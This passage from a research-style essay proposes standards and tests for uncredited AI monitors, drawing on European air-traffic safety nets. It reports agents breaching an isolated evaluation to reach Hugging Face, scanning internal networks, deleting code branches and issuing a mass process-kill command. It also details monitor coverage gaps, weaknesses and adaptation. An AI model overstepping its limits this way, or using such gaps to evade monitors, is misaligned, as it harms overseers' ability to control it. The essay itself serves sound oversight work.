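The policy also lets providers take safety nets into account when they measure the level of safety they have achieved. This addresses Brooker's point about the total system, at least for past performance. But a provider that used those measurements to show that its basic service was safe would be indirectly crediting the safety nets.

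Several of the policy's other requirements apply whether or not the provider claims any credit:

- **Assignment.** The provider formally designates a function as a safety net and declares this to the national regulator on request. The commission introduced this step because it feared that pressure for more capacity would lead providers to misuse the nets.
- **Risk compensation.** People tend to act less cautiously when they feel better protected. EUROCONTROL wants designers to allow for this and trainers to explain it to controllers.
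- **Training.** Controllers should learn what the net is for, how it works and where it doesn't. They should also know that safety depends on their keeping aircraft apart without it.
- **Reduced modes.** The net should keep working as far as feasible when other equipment fails, if necessary with fewer functions, and controllers should know its status in real time. The Zurich controller at Überlingen lacked this information.

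The requirement on reduced modes exists because a safety net can matter most when something else has failed. In the running example, the company would need its monitor most while the permission checker was down, but a monitor on the same servers would probably be down too.

EU law now sets the binding European rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017) covers how providers assess the safety of changes to their people, procedures and equipment, and its basic training course for technical staff includes safety nets. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1768* (2023) sorts equipment into three levels of scrutiny. Equipment that enables controllers to separate aircraft or prevent collisions needs a certificate from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Most navigation and surveillance equipment needs a declaration from an approved manufacturer, and less critical equipment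 needs only a statement from the provider.

The level depends on what the equipment does, so a provider cannot move equipment to a lower level by leaving it out of a risk calculation. A conflict alert seems to belong in the top level because its purpose is to help prevent collisions, although the article on certification does not name safety nets. During the transition, until 12 September 2028, providers can put even the most critical new equipment into service on the basis of their own statement.

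The ATM Master Plan, which coordinates improvements to European air traffic management, also calls for providers to install conflict alerts, monitor their performance, and train controllers to have "an appropriate level of trust" in them. European authorities can therefore promote a safeguard and set standards for it without letting providers depend on it.

### The same standard for every monitor

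AI developers could hold an uncredited monitor to the same standard as a credited safeguard, require only that it not interfere with anything credited, set requirements based on what happens when it fails, or credit it in the safety case so that they have to produce evidence for it.

An advantage of equal standards is that nobody has to decide which monitors matter. An engineer who sees no alarm doesn't know whether the safety case credits the monitor, and may be equally reassured either way. One argument may also credit a monitor that another does not, as with Anthropic's weapons classifiers, and it would be odd to maintain the same software to two standards.

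But standards for credited safeguards are mostly about working on demand, and a safeguard can be useful without meeting them. In an outline safety case for conflict alerts, EUROCONTROL (2009) gives an example requirement that the system alert controllers to 80% of eligible conflicts, with at least 30 seconds' warning in 80% of those alerts. A system that only just met this requirement would give timely warning of 64% of eligible conflicts, before counting any failures by controllers to respond. A chemical plant could not credit a safeguard that failed on 36% of demands, but few people would want to remove the conflict alert for that reason.

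The monitor in the running example, which fails on 20 of 100 demands, has the same problem. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails on no more than one in ten demands, the company would need 29 successes in a row, and this monitor has about a 0.15% chance of achieving that. The company would be right not to credit it. But if uncredited monitors had to meet the same standard, the company would also have to switch it off, even though it handles 80% of demands.

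Some AI monitors may be unable to meet such a standard however much their developers spend. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists possible objections, collected in workshops, to a safety case that relies on monitors. Two are that the behaviour of a machine-learning monitor may not be fully verifiable and that it may be too complex in practice.

### Non-interference and nothing more

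If the safety case holds without the monitor, a developer might argue that nobody needs to know how well the monitor works. The developer would only have to show that the monitor's faults cannot stop or weaken a credited safeguard. After that, engineers could change the monitor every day without revising the safety case. This rule takes the least work of the four, and developers can enforce much of it with separate servers, limited permissions and reserved processing time.

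EUROCONTROL has a similar rule that the rest of the system should remain available if a safety net fails completely. It also adds the requirements on training and risk compensation, because a controller can rely on the net without realising it even when the equipment is separate. EUROCONTROL considers this most likely when traffic is demanding, which is also when a missed conflict is hardest to recover from.

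A developer could extend the non-interference rule to people by showing that engineers reject harmful changes as reliably with the monitor as without it. That would fix the rule, but the rule would take much more work to meet. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the engineers' failure rate from 10% to 15%, the developer would need them to review about 680 harmful changes with the monitor and another 680 without it.

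Non-interference also does not cover direct harm, such as a monitor cancelling a password that the live payment system needs. Non-interference may well be enough for a monitor that only writes to a log nobody reads during normal work. The monitor in the running example can pause jobs and wake engineers, so it needs to meet further requirements.

### Standards graded by the effect of failure

EUROCONTROL's outline safety case comes closest to a graded standard. It separates the "success case", how much good an alert does when it works, from the "failure case", the harm it could do when it doesn't. A provider has to show that adding the alert doesn't increase incidents overall, that any harm is small compared with the benefit, and that the provider has reduced the harm as far as reasonably practicable.

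The table gives the four hazards that EUROCONTROL identifies, with equivalents from the running example.

| Hazard | Effect on air traffic | Equivalent for the AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers receive no alerts | More conflicts are left to pilots or luck, up to the level without alerts | The monitor stops working |
| Alerts are unreliable | The same | The monitor misses careless deletions |
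| A controller does not react effectively | The same | An engineer leaves an alarm until the end of the shift |
| There are too many nuisance or false alerts | Distraction may push conflicts above the level without alerts | Dismissing false alarms takes time from approvals |

Only the last hazard makes controllers worse off than if they had never had the alert. EUROCONTROL writes that losing the alert "merely undermines the success case", and suggests that providers could tolerate this fairly often. For example, if an alert was expected to detect 100 extra conflicts a year in one sector of airspace, a provider might decide that losing it up to ten times a year would not matter much.

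By this reasoning, the company could accept a modest detection rate from an uncredited monitor but set a firm limit on false alarms, which can use up the time of the engineers whose approval its safety case credits.

"Merely" understates the risk, however, if nobody notices the loss and engineers keep trusting the monitor. Under EUROCONTROL's outline, providers should tell controllers about a loss as soon as possible, which partly addresses this problem. A graded standard for AI monitors should treat an unnoticed failure as a separate hazard, more serious than an announced one. Regularly sending a test message that must produce an alert would reveal many failures that would otherwise go unnoticed.

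The strongest objection to grading monitors is that the developer who predicts the effects saves money by predicting mild ones. Engineers may also come to depend on a monitor in ways nobody foresaw when the company graded it. Rules in other industries reduce the first problem by assuming a bad outcome unless the owner shows otherwise. To address the second, the company must repeat the grading after watching people use the monitor.

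Grading still seems the best of the four options as a general rule, because it puts the effort where a failure would do harm. An uncredited monitor would have to meet the same standard as a credited safeguard for harmful interventions and effects on people, but a lower standard for detection.

### Credit, so that evidence must follow

Brooker wanted aviation to credit its safety nets, and the same argument could apply to AI monitors. Claims in a safety case need evidence, so the easiest way to make a developer test a monitor is to have the developer credit it in the safety case.

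*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how to justify the safety of advanced AI, recommends making the connection between standards and safety arguments explicit. It restates one of Anthropic's early standards as an argument that AI systems are likely safe if they cannot replicate on their own, or if their weights are secured and their actions on the company's servers are well enough monitored. This makes it clear that a model that can replicate needs good monitoring. An uncredited monitor is not part of any such argument, so there is nothing to derive a standard for it from.

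The danger is that the company will use the monitor's risk reduction to justify running more agents. In the earlier example, a monitor that stopped 80% of what got past the credited safeguards reduced harmful events from 0.1 to 0.041 a year. If the company's target was 0.1, it could run about 2.4 times as many agents and still meet it, assuming that every part of the risk grew in proportion. Customers would be no safer than before the company had a monitor. If the monitor failed unnoticed, the company could expect about 0.45 harmful events a year, instead of 0.185 with the original number of agents.

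European air traffic planners avoid this by ignoring conflict alerts when they decide how much traffic a controller can handle. Brooker's two targets would also help. If the company set a limit of 0.15 harmful events a year, calculated as if the monitor were absent, it could run only 1.5 times as many agents, however good the monitor was.

Crediting a monitor in a safety case also requires evidence that many developers don't yet have. A developer who had to credit every monitor would probably either claim very little for each one or claim more than the tests support. It is therefore better to let developers choose which monitors to credit, and attach obligations to those, than to require credit for every monitor.

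### "Uncredited" as a label for safeguards that failed

Suppose the company hopes to credit its monitor, tests it, and finds that it stops only 40% of harmful changes. The company then calls the monitor uncredited, leaves it running and publishes a safety case that doesn't mention the test. Engineers, customers and perhaps a regulator still know the monitor exists and feel safer because of it.

Withdrawing credit is the right response to a failed test. The objection applies when the label changes but the conclusion does not.

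An outsider can sometimes detect this from the numbers. Suppose the company's draft safety case assumed ten demands a year, credited safeguards that together failed on one in 100, and a monitor that missed one in five of those failures. That gives 0.02 harmful events a year. If the company stops crediting the monitor, the figure should rise to 0.1. If the published safety case still has 0.02, the company must have lowered another estimate. For example, it might now assume that engineers wrongly accept one harmful change in 50 instead of one in ten, and a reviewer should ask what new evidence supports that.

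Failed tests also affect how much weight to give the successful ones. Suppose the company builds ten monitors that each fail on 20% of demands, and tests each on ten planted jobs. Each monitor has about an 11% chance of a perfect score. If their results are independent, there is about a 68% chance that at least one of the ten gets a perfect score. The company could credit that monitor, publish its perfect score, and call the other nine uncredited, even though all ten are equally reliable.

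Assignment is a partial remedy, although EUROCONTROL's commission introduced it for another reason. The commentary recommends that the provider tell the regulator when it first plans a safety net, and follow this with an early safety argument covering the net's intended use, limitations and effects on the rest of the system. Similarly, before testing each monitor, an AI developer could record what it expects from that monitor, then keep every result and give the reason whenever a monitor loses credit. An auditor could then see any relabelling, though the records wouldn't prevent it.

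The remedy depends on someone outside the team reading the record. Even in aviation, the policy calls for a declaration only if the regulator requests one, whereas the commentary recommends that providers notify the regulator every time. Routine notification is better for AI monitors, because reviewers can't ask about a monitor they have never heard of.

### Requirements that drive out useful monitors

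The opposite objection is that heavy requirements would lead developers to drop monitors that do some good. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares layers of imperfect safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which can substantially reduce infections together although none is fully effective alone.

Under the 2003 aviation policy, a safety net brought a provider assessment costs but no credit, the combination most likely to discourage its use. In the running example, the monitor prevents 0.059 harmful events a year. If each event costs the company $2 million and its customers another $8 million, the monitor saves the company $118,000 a year. If new requirements cost the company $150,000 a year, it would save $32,000 a year by switching the monitor off, while its customers would lose $472,000.

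There is weak evidence that providers neglected uncredited alerts. A 2004 EUROCONTROL survey found that most existing conflict alerts could work as efficient safety nets, but that providers did not always use those capabilities effectively, and it identified 14 areas of concern. Providers had at least kept the alerts running. The neglect is roughly what Brooker would have predicted, but the policy was only about a year old and many of the systems must have been older, so it may have had other causes.

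The objection also assumes that the dropped monitor was useful. A company that has never tested its monitor doesn't know whether it reaches the break-even point, which was about 47% in the earlier calculation.

Finding out whether an uncredited monitor does more good than harm takes much less evidence than a credited safeguard would need. If the company planted 1,000 harmful changes and the monitor stopped at least eight of the ten or so that got past the credited safeguards, the company could be 95% confident that the monitor stopped more than 47% of such changes. A monitor that actually stopped 80% would pass this test about two times in three. The company would also need reasonable estimates of the harm the monitor does, and limiting the monitor's powers makes those estimates less expensive to get.

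Requirements beyond this level are harder to justify for an uncredited monitor. If a monitor is valuable to the public but not to the developer, a regulator could instead require the developer to have it, as European plans do with conflict alerts. The developer could then no longer switch the monitor off to avoid testing it.

### What is different about AI monitors

A conflict alert takes years to specify and install, but a developer can add an AI monitor in an afternoon by writing a new prompt for an existing model. Even a simple approval process could therefore take more work than building the monitor, which makes the incentive objection stronger for AI than for aviation.

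False alarms also add up as the company adds monitors. If it ran ten monitors like the one that raised 50 false alarms a day, and their false alarms were independent, they would flag about 490 harmless jobs a day. Each monitor might pass an individual assessment, but no engineer could investigate all those flags. Limits on false alarms should therefore apply to the total that reaches each engineer.

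Frequent changes make aviation's procedures hard to copy. For equipment that needs only the provider's own statement, the guidance in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for ATM/ANS* (2024) treats new or modified software functions as a major change, so the provider must issue the statement again. A company that changed its monitor's functions every week would issue 52 statements a year, and people would soon stop reading them. Sorting changes by their possible effects would be more practical. A reworded prompt could go through a set of automatic tests, while a new power, such as cancelling passwords, would need a fresh assessment. The company should also run the tests whenever it updates the agents.

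The difference with the least precedent is that a capable AI model may adapt to its monitor. Pilots do not look for flight paths that a conflict alert handles badly, so EUROCONTROL's policy can require providers to tell every controller about those weaknesses. An AI company has a reason to keep the same information secret, as Anthropic does with the known weaknesses of its offline monitor. For example, engineers need to know if the lack of an alert is little reassurance when an agent deletes files, but an agent that learned this could use it to hide a harmful change. Agents could read the warning if the company put it in the same code repository as its other documentation, so the company would have to train engineers through a channel that agents can't access, and accept that some of the information may still leak.

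Adaptation also changes which standards are worth setting. A monitor's measured detection rate may fall once a model learns what the monitor misses, so a demanding detection standard could take a lot of work to meet and soon be out of date. A restriction on the monitor's powers doesn't depend on the model's behaviour in the same way. If the monitor has no permission to cancel passwords, an agent can't trick it into cancelling one, whatever the agent has learned.

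## What should be tested in a monitor that carries no credit?

A developer that claims no risk reduction from a monitor still has to check how the monitor could cause harm or mislead people, because those effects don't depend on what the safety case claims. It doesn't have to show how much harm the monitor prevents. The company in the running example therefore needs the first six tests in this table, and needs the last two only if it wants to claim credit.

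| Test | Needed at zero credit? | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Injected faults (crash, delay, wrong verdict) | Yes | A faulty monitor stops or weakens access restrictions or human approval |
| Rate and consequences of false stops | Yes | Pauses damage data or lead to risky repairs |
| Measured coverage | Yes | Agents work where the monitor reads nothing |
| Detection of silent outages | Yes | The monitor stops working and engineers keep trusting it |
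| Delivery of alerts to a person | Yes | Alerts reach nobody, arrive too late or lead to no action |
| Repeat tests after each change of model, prompt or filter | Yes | An update undoes an earlier result |
| Detection rate on realistic and hard cases | Only for credit | The monitor misses more than the company claims |
| Independence from other safeguards | Only for credit | The monitor misses the same changes that engineers miss |

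The company also has to measure the monitor's detection rate if it cites a lack of flags as evidence that the agents rarely misbehave, because doing so credits the monitor indirectly.

### Breaking the monitor on purpose

The company can test non-interference in a copy of its live systems that holds invented customer data. It prepares 300 requests that the access restrictions should refuse and 20 risky changes that should wait for an engineer. It runs them once without the monitor as a baseline, then repeats the run with a different fault each time:

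- Crash: stop the monitor in the middle of a job, then restart it while the agents are busy, because a restart can overload anything the monitor shares with the permission checker.
- Delay: hold back each of the monitor's replies for 30 seconds, then indefinitely.
- Wrong verdict: make the monitor flag every job, then none.

In every run, the permission checker should refuse all 300 requests about as quickly as in the baseline, and no risky change should take effect without approval. If a forbidden request succeeds only when the monitor is down, some part of the system is treating a lack of output from the monitor as permission.

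The wrong verdicts test people as well as software. When the monitor flags everything, the engineer on duty must handle many alerts and still review changes carefully. The company can also see whether engineers still reject harmful changes when the monitor flags nothing, although measuring a small decline in how often they do so would take hundreds of reviews.

If the permission checker refuses all 300 requests under one fault, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar requests would get through under that fault. These runs mostly use machine time, so the company can repeat them often. They don't cover faults that nobody thought to inject.

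### Counting false stops and following them up

False alarm rates are fairly easy to measure because harmless jobs are plentiful. The company can run the monitor in shadow mode, where the monitor records which jobs it would have paused but doesn't pause them. If it wrongly flags 50 of 10,000 harmless jobs, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is about 0.37% to 0.66%.

Someone has to judge whether each flag was correct, because the number of flags doesn't show how many were mistakes. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer's team reports that roughly 10% of its coding sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block by Anthropic's classifier. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false ones.

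The shadow run should use the settings that the company plans to use in practice, because settings also affect the result. For example, Anthropic's classifier blocks routine operations, such as pushing code to a company's own source-control account, until the company lists the code repositories and cloud storage it trusts.

Once the monitor is live, user overrides give a rough running count of its false alarms. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a long-running agent and alert its user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. A user in a hurry might also override a true alarm, so someone should check a sample of the overrides.

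Shadow mode can't show what a false stop does, because it doesn't stop anything. To find out, the company could pause 60 jobs at random moments in the copied system and have engineers restart them without knowing that the pauses were a test. It would then check whether the pause damaged any records, whether anyone widened an agent's permissions, and whether the repair involved a new risky change.

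If none of the 60 pauses does lasting damage, the true rate of damaging pauses could still be as high as 5%. With 100 false stops a year, that would mean five damaging ones. The company should therefore also test pauses on its riskiest jobs, such as database conversions, at the points where half-finished work would do the most harm.

### Coverage, and the July 2026 evaluation

Coverage is the share of the agents' actions that the monitor reads. If a monitor detects 90% of the harmful actions it reads but reads 60% of all actions, it catches about 54% of harmful actions. It catches fewer if harmful actions are more common among the actions it doesn't read.

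Before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had monitors that could read its models' reasoning, including their plans. It ran them on many of its most advanced training runs and on most internal use of coding agents. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI's technical report adds that the company had focused its monitoring more on internal coding than on research.

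OpenAI made that choice because it considered internal deployments and its most advanced training runs the riskiest work. These could combine capable models with tools, sensitive systems and network access. The evaluation, by contrast, ran in an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards there so that they wouldn't hide how capable the models were at hacking.

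When the isolation failed, the agents had fewer safeguards than usual and no monitor was reading their reasoning. A monitor that only read and reported would not have lowered the models' test scores. If a company skips monitoring wherever it trusts another safeguard, it will have no monitor when that safeguard fails.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This wide coverage takes substantial extra computing, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. Anthropic disclosed in its April 2026 Mythos Preview report that its offline monitoring did not cover most evaluations, or reinforcement learning, which has separate monitors. Anthropic logs nearly all of that work, so staff can investigate it later, but logging alone won't alert them to a problem.

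To measure coverage, the company in the running example needs a list of agent actions from a source other than the monitor, such as the servers' command logs. The company looks for a record of the monitor reading each action, then calculates the share of actions with a record for each type of job. For each type with low coverage, it also notes what the agents could reach if the access restrictions failed. It might find, for example, that agents in a test environment with a copy of the customer database go unmonitored.

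A monitor can also check only some of the actions within a job. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of Anthropic's classifier in which file edits inside the project folder never reached it. The published figures imply that the classifier never received 51 of the 142 actions that should have been blocked, or 36%. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it said each tool call went through a classifier, so it may have closed this gap since the test.

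If a monitor reads a random sample of actions, the company should calculate coverage separately for jobs and for single actions. A monitor that reads a quarter of actions has a 94% chance of reading at least one action in a ten-action job, but if only one of those ten is harmful, it has a 25% chance of reading that one.

### Noticing when the monitor has stopped

Sending the monitor a harmless test job containing a command that it should always flag is a better check than confirming that its program is running. The program can keep running when its log feed has broken and it is reading nothing, or when the service that sends alerts is down. The company sends a test job every hour by the same route as real jobs.

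If the alert doesn't arrive within 15 minutes, a separate timer messages the engineers that the monitor is down and puts a warning on the screen where they approve changes. The timer has to run on different servers and send messages through a different service, or the same outage could stop messages from both the monitor and the timer.

Under this schedule, an outage could go unnoticed for up to 75 minutes. If the agents complete 10,000 jobs a day at a steady rate, about 520 would finish unmonitored in that time. The company can use this figure to decide whether hourly checks are frequent enough.

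The company should also test how quickly engineers notice that the monitor has stopped working. It can disconnect the log feed, the monitor's model and the alert service, one at a time and without warning, and record how long each failure goes unnoticed. OpenAI is adding similar tests across its research systems, using automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work as intended.

Each route that agents use needs its own test job. Anthropic's weapons classifiers were absent from contractors' conversations for about 11 months, and a test message sent through the main product would not have revealed the gap. A passing test job shows only that the monitor is connected and catches something obvious, so the job can keep passing while the monitor gets worse at catching everything else.

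### Getting an alert to someone who acts on it

For this test, the company stages a harmful job in a safe copy of the system, without telling the engineer on duty when. Some drills should happen at night and at weekends. The alert has to go through every filter and arrive among the usual false alarms, because an engineer who receives one alert on a quiet afternoon will probably do better than one who has already dismissed 40 false alarms.

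The company records when the harmful action happened, when the monitor flagged it, when the engineer opened the alert and when the job stopped. It compares the total delay with how quickly that kind of harm happens. If the job stops in time in 20 out of 20 drills, the company can be 95% confident that it would stop in time for at least 86% of similar alerts.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the policy researcher Küsters argues that being able to detect misbehaviour in one record of an agent's work is different from raising useful alerts across millions of them. His conclusion that reading models' reasoning therefore offers little practical protection seems too strong, because OpenAI's monitors have since led staff to stop real work. But a drill that uses one hand-picked record wouldn't address his objection about scale.

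The test should cover what the engineer decides to do about an alert. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning for ways into other machines on its research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking evaluation in which agents were using a software store as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. The alert had reached the right people, and they understood much of what was happening, so the response would have passed a drill that ended when somebody opened the alert.

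OpenAI has since begun building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page. The company in the running example could test the same feature by leaving a page unanswered, provided the automatic stop can't leave a database half converted.

### Retesting after a change

A change that improves one result can make another worse. According to gu-log (2026), which summarises Anthropic's figures, the first stage of its blocking classifier wrongly stopped 8.5% of real actions, and adding a second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on real cases where agents went beyond what users wanted. A team that retested only false stops would not have seen this rise.

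The company should keep a fixed set of saved transcripts, some harmful and some harmless. It should run the old and new versions of the monitor on all of them and look at the cases where the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on nine harmful transcripts, and the new version misses eight that the old one caught. If the versions were equally good, a result at least that bad would happen only about 2% of the time. This comparison needs far fewer cases than estimating each version's detection rate separately.

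If a safety case gives a monitor no credit, a drop in the monitor's detection rate wouldn't invalidate the case, but engineers would need to know that the absence of an alarm is now weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

Saved transcripts are less useful when the agent changes, because they show how the old agent behaved. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that the ability to detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning may be fragile when developers change the training method, data or scale. OpenAI's report of a decline with its Astra model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, suggests this is a practical concern. After each agent update, the company should give the new agent the same staged tasks and test the monitor on the new agent's behaviour. OpenAI found that replayed tasks don't always lead to the same misbehaviour, so the company should run each task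 several times.

The company can run the fault tests, test jobs and saved transcripts automatically after every change. Drills and reviews of false stops take people's time, so the company might do those monthly, and immediately after any change to the alerts or to what the monitor can do.

### How many cases a detection claim needs

If a monitor has a detection rate of *d*, its chance of catching *n* independent harmful cases in a row is *d*ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least *d*, a company needs a streak long enough that a monitor with exactly that rate would achieve it no more than 5% of the time:

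*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*d*).

For a rate of 90%, this gives 29 cases, and for 99% it gives 299. The number rises if the monitor misses any.

| Misses | Cases needed to show 90% | Cases needed to show 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

A good monitor that detects 95% of cases has only about a 23% chance of passing the shortest test, which requires catching 29 in a row. With 61 cases and two misses allowed, its chance of passing rises to about 41%. The company has to choose the number of cases and allowed misses before testing, because almost any monitor will eventually pass if the company keeps testing until it gets 29 successes in a row.

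The cases also have to be independent. Twenty cases run three times each produce 60 results, but they contain much less information than 60 different cases, because a monitor that misses a case in one run will often miss it in the other two.

More importantly, the 95% confidence covers only chance differences in which cases the company drew from a larger pool, not the possibility that real harmful jobs come from a different pool. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of password thefts and 40% of careless deletions. If nine in ten test cases are thefts and the rest are deletions, it will score about 90%. If real cases are split evenly between the two, it will catch about 68%. Testing more cases from the original pool would only make the company more confident in the 90% figure.

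Tests of Anthropic's blocking classifier show that the differences can be large. The second row comes from Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026), and the last row from BestHub.

| Harmful cases | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 1,000 invented attempts to steal data | 94% |
| Dangerous commands inserted into paid testers' sessions | 89% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | 83% |
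| 142 actions from an outside test of four software maintenance tasks | 19% |

The outside test varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage an action could do, so it may have contained more ambiguous cases than a company would usually see. A Claude model labelled which actions were harmful, with some human checking, and Anthropic's staff might have disagreed with some of the labels. The classifier may also have changed between tests. Even so, a company that used only the first row would expect to miss about one case in 17, but the true miss rate for its own work could be several times higher. The 52 real actions are probably the most relevant, but there are so few that the lower 95% bound on the detection rate is about 72%.

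A company that wants credit therefore needs both realistic test cases and hard ones. Its own incident log is a good source of realistic cases. Anthropic's log includes an agent that deleted branches of code after misreading an instruction and another that tried to change the structure of a live database. The second incident is close to what the company in the running example fears. For hard cases, testers should try to find harmful changes that the monitor misses, and the company should report those results separately from the average.

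Public test sets can help a company get started. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the data they use to test whether a model's reasoning reveals misbehaviour. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations*, METR (2026) suggests using such measurements to decide how much monitoring, and what kind, a powerful agent needs. For example, a low detection rate on deletions might justify checking every deletion before it happens.

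Developers' reports don't always give enough detail for this. Before restoring limited internal access to its long-running agent, OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents with the new monitor running. It reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before and that the misses were all low-severity, but it gave no detection rate. OpenAI had rebuilt the safeguards because of incidents like these, so the replay mainly tested whether the new safeguards fixed known problems.

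One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have ended every process the agent had permission to end on that machine. The command did no damage because it timed out. If the company in the running example scores its monitor on harm prevented, the company should still count this as a miss, since a similar command might work next time.

### The Mythos Preview tests

Anthropic's Mythos Preview report gives some of the most detailed published results for a monitor in real use. Its two offline monitors each flagged roughly 1% of internal traffic. Nearly all of it was presumably harmless, so this is a fair estimate of the false alarm rate before any filtering. One monitor caught 72% of invented examples of harmful reasoning, and the other caught 97% of attempts at secret side tasks in a public benchmark in which the agent reasoned before acting.

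Anthropic also reported the number of cases for some tests of the second monitor and its filter. The right-hand column shows the lowest detection rate consistent with each result at 95% confidence.

| Test | Caught | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Secret side tasks that Mythos Preview completed in an internal test | 93% of 69 | 85% |
| Staged attacks by Anthropic staff | 5 of 5 | 55% |
| Real transcripts chosen for reckless behaviour or security risk | 5 of 7 | 34% |
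| Staged attacks that came through the second-stage filter | 4 of 5 | 34% |

The first result is the strongest, but Anthropic had told the model in those cases to pursue a hidden goal. A model acting for its own reasons might leave different traces. The real transcripts are closest to the running example, but seven cases are too few to distinguish a good monitor from a poor one. Staff had often found these transcripts without the monitor's help, but apparently not always, and any that the monitor had found would inflate its measured detection rate.

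The bound in the last row comes from the chance that at least four of five true flags get through, which is 5*s*⁴(1 − *s*) + *s*⁵ if the filter surfaces a share *s* of them. This is 5% when *s* is about 0.34, so a filter that loses almost two-thirds of true flags could still have produced the result. To claim 90% after one miss, Anthropic would need 46 cases in total, so 41 more without another miss. Planting that many in ordinary traffic seems feasible for a company of its size.

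Even with more cases, the result would apply only to the filter that Anthropic tested, and Anthropic has kept changing its filters without retesting detection. Adversarial testing found weaknesses in the monitoring, and an agent that knows how to exploit those weaknesses could be detected less often than any of these averages.

The report also shows why a developer should publish detection rates and false alarms together. Anthropic switched the second monitor from a version that gave an immediate verdict to one that reasons first. Detection in the 69-case test rose from 70% to 93%, while the share of internal traffic flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%. The extra detection might easily justify three times as many flags if the safety case credited the monitor, but if it doesn't, the company would first have to check that the extra alarms don't take engineers away from the approvals the safety case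 does credit.

### Testing whether safeguards fail together

To claim that a monitor adds to human approval, the company has to know how often the monitor catches harmful changes that engineers miss. It can measure this by giving the same 200 harmful changes to the monitor and the engineers separately, so that neither sees the other's verdict. This is more efficient than waiting for harmful changes to get past the engineers, which would produce very few cases.

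Suppose the monitor and the engineers each miss 20 of the 200 changes. If their failures were independent, about two changes (1%) would get past both. If ten (5%) get past both, each safeguard still misses 20 in total, but the monitor misses half of the changes that engineers miss and only about 6% of the changes that they catch.

A good result is harder to interpret. Even if the monitor misses only two of the 20 changes that engineers missed, the data are consistent with a miss rate of up to 28% on such changes, so the company should also look for likely reasons that both would miss the same change. It could show the monitor and the engineers a set of harmful changes, with and without the same false explanation attached. If the explanation makes both miss more changes, they share a weakness, and the company could remove the explanation from what the monitor reads and repeat the test.
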